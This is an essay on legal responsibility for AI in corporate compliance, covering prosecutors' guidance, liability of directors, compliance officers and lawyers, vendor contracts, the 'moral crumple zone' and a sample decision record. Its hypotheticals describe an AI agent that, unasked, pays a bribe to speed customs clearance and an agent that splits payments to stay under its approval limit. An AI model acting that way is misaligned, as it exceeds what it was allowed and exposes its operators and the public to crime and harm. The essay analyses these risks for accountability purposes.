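If the equipment maker faces prosecutors, the quality of its AI controls will affect how they treat it. The Department of Justice's September 2024 compliance guidance was still in use this year, according to Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement, Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential*. The guidance lists questions for prosecutors, but the department warns that they are neither a checklist nor a formula. Prosecutors may ask how a company enforces accountability for its use of AI, whether it spends far more on technology to win business than to catch misconduct, and how quickly it can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values. A company that took 72 days to notice a mistake, as Anthropic did with the false police tip, would not have a good answer to the last question.

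The question "What baseline of human decision-making is used to assess AI?" is harder to interpret, because the department does not say what baseline it expects. The natural reading is that a company should know how well people make a decision before it lets software make it, because nobody can tell whether 90% recall is good without knowing what the staff achieve.

The choice of human baseline can determine whether an AI appears to outperform staff. Suppose the equipment maker tests its analysts and software on 200 old alerts, 40 of which full investigations confirmed as breaches. Analysts given 20 minutes per alert recognise 38 of the 40, analysts given four minutes recognise 34, and the software recognises 36. The company could truthfully report that its AI outperforms its staff, but only because it gives them too little time. It should report both human figures, along with the number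 of proper payments that the people and the software each wrongly escalated. If it plans to have a reviewer work with the software, it should also test the two together.

In a test this small, a difference of two cases could easily be due to chance. The company would need several hundred confirmed breaches to distinguish 90% from 95% with any confidence. The old alerts are also limited to payments that the old system flagged, so the company should add breaches that came to light in other ways, such as through the hotline. Otherwise, the test will not cover misconduct that the old system missed.

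### The memorandum of December 3, 2026

The department's new memorandum calls all AI "Super Intelligence", the government's term, although AI researchers normally reserve that word for systems far more capable than people. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on September 29 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the new term includes everything in the existing legal definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. Existing laws and contracts keep the old term, so a compliance team searching federal documents needs to look for both.

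The Department of Justice's Super Intelligence Task Force, set up in October, is responsible for developing guidance on how to evaluate compliance measures. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* adds that the task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an investigation involving AI, and again before they bring charges or settle. This may help prosecutors treat companies more consistently.

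The memorandum treats AI like any other product under existing law. Smalley reports that unplanned behaviour by AI does not in itself make a company criminally liable. Prosecutors will ask whether people took part wilfully or were wilfully blind.

Suppose the equipment maker tells an agent to get ventilators through a foreign customs office faster, and the agent pays a "consulting fee" to an inspector's brother. Nobody asked for or expected the payment, so on those facts alone, prosecutors would struggle to find anyone with criminal intent. In March, a logistics manager sees the payment in the agent's log, realises what it is for, and leaves the agent running because the shipments now clear in two days. Any later payments can't reasonably be called unplanned, because the manager knew what the agent was doing and let it continue.

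Under the test the Supreme Court described in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a manager is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. A manager who suspects the fees are bribes and tells staff to stop sending the log probably meets this test. Carelessness, such as never thinking to read the log, is not enough. The standard is lower in some civil cases, such as those under money-laundering law, where reckless disregard can be enough.

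Prosecutors may also give credit to a risk-based programme that devoted "appropriate attention and resources" to AI, even if it failed to prevent misconduct. The department said almost the same about high-risk transactions in its 2024 guidance. The credit is discretionary and affects how prosecutors treat a company, not whether an employee's bribe was a crime. It is more likely to help a company that can show it detected the problem early.

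Prosecutors have good reason not to accept technical permissions or an instruction to "follow the law" as enough. An instruction takes little effort to write, and a company needs testing to show that the instruction changed the software's behaviour. Permissions can leave large gaps. An agent that may spend up to $10,000 per payment without approval could make 20 payments of $9,000 to the same person, $180,000 in all, without exceeding its permission. The equipment maker would also need a limit on the total, someone to monitor that total, and evidence that the agent stops when it reaches the limit.

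Prosecutors will consider whether a company's leaders appear to understand the risks of its AI and have dealt with them, so an executive who can only refer prosecutors to the vendor would not help the company. The memorandum also cites a White House accord from September, which six AI companies signed voluntarily. The accord calls for rigorous internal controls and quick correction of problems, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it also covers audits and board oversight. The equipment maker did not sign the accord and has no duty to follow it, but it can expect questions on these subjects.

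The department does not require any particular technology, testing method or record. That suits companies of different sizes, but no company can prove it did enough by pointing to a list of requirements. Prosecutors have not had time to apply the memorandum to a real case, so companies can still only guess how much credit they will get.

### Directors and executives

Prosecutors may pursue individuals as well as the company. Mondaq's *Compliance And Self-Disclosure Of Misconduct Must Be Top Priorities For Corporate Organizations* describes a May 2025 policy that made prosecuting employees and executives who commit crimes the Criminal Division's first priority.

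In its sentencing guidelines, the U.S. Sentencing Commission expects directors to know what the compliance programme contains and how it operates, and to exercise reasonable oversight of it. If software closes most of the alerts and directors do not know this, they can hardly claim to know how the programme operates. Delaware law also requires directors to respond to red flags that reach them.

Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The statute refers to people, and it is unclear whether AI could count as an expert. It is safer for an officer to check an AI-written report and present it as the officer's own, so that a named person takes responsibility for it.

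Executives at a maker of hospital equipment may face a stricter rule. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president under federal food and drug law for rats in a warehouse, even though he had delegated the problem to subordinates he considered dependable. The Court did so because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation, and an earlier problem at another warehouse had warned him that his system might not work. The same law covers medical devices. An executive who learns that the company's AI has misfiled reports of faulty ventilators, and keeps using it to handle them, would be in a similar position to Park.

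Under Britain's Senior Managers regime, each senior manager at a financial firm has a written statement of responsibilities, so it is clear in advance which executive will answer for a failure. The regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. When a firm breaches a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but they must show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Lawmakers originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

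In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca £81,620 under the regime because, as chief information officer of TSB, he had not done enough to make sure that a supplier was ready for the bank's 2018 move to a new computer system. Many customers lost access to their accounts after the move. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who accepts a vendor's word that its model works could fail in the same way.

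US law has no general equivalent, so after a failure investigators often have to reconstruct who was responsible for what. The equipment maker could borrow the useful part by naming one executive for each of the thresholds, the analysts' workload and the vendor, and having each sign a one-page description of the job. This would make it harder for an executive to claim later that somebody else was responsible for a poor decision, though it would not prevent poor decisions.

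### Compliance officers and the Haider case

Thomas Haider ran compliance at the money-transfer company MoneyGram from 2003 to 2008. During those years, fraudsters tricked people into sending money through MoneyGram outlets, some of whose operators were part of the fraud. In 2014, FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on him personally. He argued that the law allowed such penalties only against companies, but a federal court in Minnesota rejected that argument in 2016. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban on compliance work at money-transfer companies.

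Haider accepted responsibility for failing to close particular outlets despite strong evidence against them, and for having no policy on when to close risky ones. He also accepted that he had set up the programme so that analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally did not receive the fraud department's information about outlets. This last failure could easily recur with AI. If the equipment maker's hotline complaints sit in a separate system and never reach its payment model, someone designed it that way or failed to notice, most likely the chief compliance officer.

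Because Haider settled, no court decided how serious a failure must be to make a compliance officer personally liable. Compliance officers worried that regulators would judge honest decisions with hindsight, and that good people would leave the profession. In 2021, the New York City Bar Association and other groups proposed that before charging a compliance officer over a failed programme, the SEC should ask whether the officer had made a good-faith effort, whether the failure was fundamental and persistent, and whether a lack of resources had hindered the officer. The SEC's head of enforcement said in 2023 that it generally pursued compliance officers who had joined in misconduct, misled regulators or failed wholesale in their duties. That statement does not bind the SEC, or FinCEN, which is a separate agency.

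Other measures expand what officers must certify. New York's financial regulator requires each bank's board or a senior officer to confirm every year that the bank's transaction monitoring meets its rules. In 2022, the Justice Department began asking chief compliance officers to sign certificates in some corporate settlements. Anyone who signs such a certificate for an AI system needs the test results, the reasons for the threshold and a list of what the system does not cover.

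A compliance officer without enough staff should put the problem in writing. At the lower threshold in the earlier example, the equipment maker needs five analysts. If the chief compliance officer asks for five and explains what one analyst will miss, but the chief financial officer approves only one, much of the responsibility for the missed alerts shifts to the chief financial officer. A compliance officer who certifies the system without raising the shortage remains responsible for them.

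### Lawyers

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the ordinary professional rules to generative AI. Lawyers must reasonably understand what a tool can and cannot do, and must protect clients' information. They need the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough. Law firm managers must set policies and supervise staff who use AI. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules.

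How much a lawyer must check an AI tool's output depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of contracts need not read them all after checking the tool's summaries against a smaller set and finding them accurate. This is a sensible rule for routine work. But accuracy on ordinary contracts is weak evidence that the tool will correctly summarise one written to conceal a bribe, so the general counsel should read the distributor's contract herself.

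Courts have been firmest about invented citations. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a federal case in Wyoming, a lawyer used his firm's AI tool and filed a motion citing nine cases, eight of which did not exist. In February 2025, the judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. She also fined two colleagues $1,000 each for letting their signatures go on the motion without reading it. In July 2025, the judge in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal case in Alabama, found that fines were not deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One had added the false citations using ChatGPT, and the other two had not checked them.

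A made-up citation is easy to detect because anyone can look up whether the judgment exists. Few courts have had to decide how much checking is enough when an AI summary leaves out an important email. The rule that whoever signs is responsible would still apply, and a lawyer could not excuse the omission by showing that everything in the summary was true.

### What a vendor contract can shift

A vendor knows far more than its customers about how its model works, and can change the model overnight. Yet standard contracts tend to leave most of the risk with the customer. Many cap the vendor's liability at the fees for the past year and exclude indirect losses. If the equipment maker pays $300,000 a year for its monitoring system, and a missed bribe leads to $60 million in penalties and legal fees, such a cap would cover at most 0.5% of the loss.

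The company can negotiate for a higher liability cap, or for payment when a defined failure occurs, such as an outage that leaves payments unmonitored for a day. Terms that give it control may be more useful, and it should ask for notice before the vendor changes the model, the right to test the new version on its own cases, access to the logs, and help in an investigation. Prosecutors ask who at a company oversees outsourced compliance work and how the company has assessed it, and without these terms the company may have little to tell them.

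A company cannot transfer its legal duties to a vendor by contract. It still has to keep accurate accounts and obey sanctions law, and its executives still sign their own certificates. The company may also be unable to rely on a vendor's promise to cover a fine. The SEC usually requires those who settle to agree not to seek reimbursement of a civil penalty from anyone else, and courts may refuse to enforce an indemnity for deliberate wrongdoing.

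Vendors may also be directly liable. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him when he applied for jobs with its customers. In 2024, a federal court in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it part of the decision to reject applicants. If that theory succeeds, vendors that score employees for misconduct may face similar claims. The employer would normally still be liable.

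### The reviewer and the moral crumple zone

The analyst who clicked "approve" is the easiest person to blame, since her name is on the closure. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and its makers.

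One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and suddenly handed control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude. In both cases, much of the early blame fell on the operators.

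Elish's argument fits much of the analyst's situation. At the lower threshold, the analyst receives 100 alerts a day and has four minutes for each, while a careful review takes 20. At that pace, she would finish 21 and leave 79 unopened. Someone else chose the threshold, the number of analysts and what the summary contains.

On the earlier assumptions, hurried analysts would miss about 29 of the 194 breaches flagged in a quarter, and analysts with enough time would miss about ten. The workload therefore causes about 19 of the 29 misses, or two-thirds. Nobody could say for certain whether the distributor was one of the 19, but a manager who punishes the analyst for missing it is probably punishing her for a staffing decision.

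She did control some things. She could have told her manager that four minutes was too little, or refused to mark a contract as read when she had not opened it. People in her position are sometimes to blame. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, although federal investigators also criticised its safety practices. The driver could have been watching the road, even if it is reasonable to object that the company escaped charges.

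Defenders of named responsibility reply that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result. If everyone shares the blame, each reviewer can assume that somebody else has checked. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) found some experimental support for this. In simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed, people who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors.

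The reply is convincing for an analyst who has the time and authority to act on her concern. But an analyst with four minutes for a 20-minute review cannot make up the difference by being more careful. Fear of blame may instead lead her to escalate everything, or to write notes that make a quick review look thorough. The executive who sets the staffing and the threshold can give her the missing 16 minutes, so naming that executive should produce more useful care than naming the analyst alone. The analyst should answer for what she did with the time she had, and for being honest about it.

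### A decision record for the distributor case

To divide responsibility this way, a company needs to know afterwards what each person saw and could have done. If a compliance officer takes over the held seventh payment on Monday morning and escalates the matter, the decision record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Escalate the six payments to the distributor. Keep the seventh on hold |
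| Date and time | Monday, 11:20 a.m. |
| Who decided | Name of the compliance officer on duty, acting under the escalation policy |
| Evidence examined | Distributor contract, six invoices, six approvals, 18 months of sales records, all read in the original |
| Evidence missing | Proof of the distributor's services. Nobody has searched emails or interviewed anyone |
| What the AI suggested | Score of 0.91. The language model proposed asking the approver for an explanation |
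| AI version and access | Model version and date. It could read the payment and contract files, but not emails or hotline reports |
| Officer's first view | Escalate, entered at 11:05 before the AI's proposal appeared |
| Response to the AI | Rejected. The regional sales head approved all six payments, so a query could warn him |
| Reasons | The contract provides for 8% of sales. None of the six payments matches that figure |
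| Recipients | Chief compliance officer and general counsel. Nobody in the region |
| Next step and deadline | General counsel to decide by 5 p.m. on Wednesday who will investigate |
| What would change the decision | A signed amendment that sets a fixed commission |
| Time and workload | 70 minutes. 34 other alerts waiting |

The officer writes the reasons for the decision, and software can fill in most of the rest of the record. The software should save the AI's actual output, because the vendor may have replaced the model by the time anyone asks about the decision, and the new model may give a different answer. Corrections go in as dated additions, since a record rewritten after the outcome is known is worth very little.

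Companies are most likely to leave out the fields for workload and for evidence that was unavailable at the time of the decision. Recording the missing evidence guards against hindsight, because an email discovered in June cannot show that the officer was careless in January. Recording the workload shows who was short of time. If 50 consecutive records show four-minute reviews and a long queue, the executive responsible for staffing will struggle to blame the analyst.

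A full record might take ten minutes to fill in, so completing one for each of the 2,176 alerts that the higher threshold raises in a quarter would take about 363 hours. The equipment maker should therefore keep full records for decisions that need a person's judgement, perhaps 40 a quarter, which would take less than seven hours. An automatic log is enough for a duplicate alert.

### A full record and an opponent who may read it

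The record is ordinary business paperwork and probably not privileged, so prosecutors or shareholders may obtain it. They would look for a sentence that shows when the company knew about the bribes, or for an AI warning that an officer rejected. Some lawyers will therefore advise the company to write down as little as possible.

That advice also has drawbacks. Prosecutors ask whether a company has properly documented its investigations, and Mondaq lists appropriate retention of business records among the conditions for a declination. Baker Botts notes that the prompts and instructions energy traders used to train their AI could count as trade data, which some sellers must retain for five years. A company without records also has difficulty proving that it was careful. It must explain to prosecutors how its managers learned of problems and responded, even though the December memorandum prescribes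 no recordkeeping procedure.

Full records also put a single bad decision in context. Suppose the AI recommended escalating 50 matters last year and officers rejected 45 of the recommendations. One of those 45 matters later proves to involve bribery, and the shareholders' lawyers quote the record of it in court. If the other 44 rejections were right, the company can show that its officers were using their judgement, but only if it kept the records of those decisions too. If many of the 44 were also wrong, the records will hurt the company, and it is difficult to see why the law should protect the company from them.

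The equipment maker can reduce the risk by keeping each record short and factual. It should set a retention period in advance and apply it to all records alike, then suspend deletion as soon as it expects litigation or an investigation. Keeping an awkward record is much safer than destroying or falsifying it, which is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison if done to obstruct a federal investigation.

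Most of the avoidable harm comes from loose wording. The officer can support the statement "None of the six payments matches 8% of sales", but on Monday morning "These are obviously bribes" is a guess, which an opponent would present as something she knew. She should leave the question of whether they were bribes to the general counsel but record every fact that made her suspicious, including the ones that look bad for the company.
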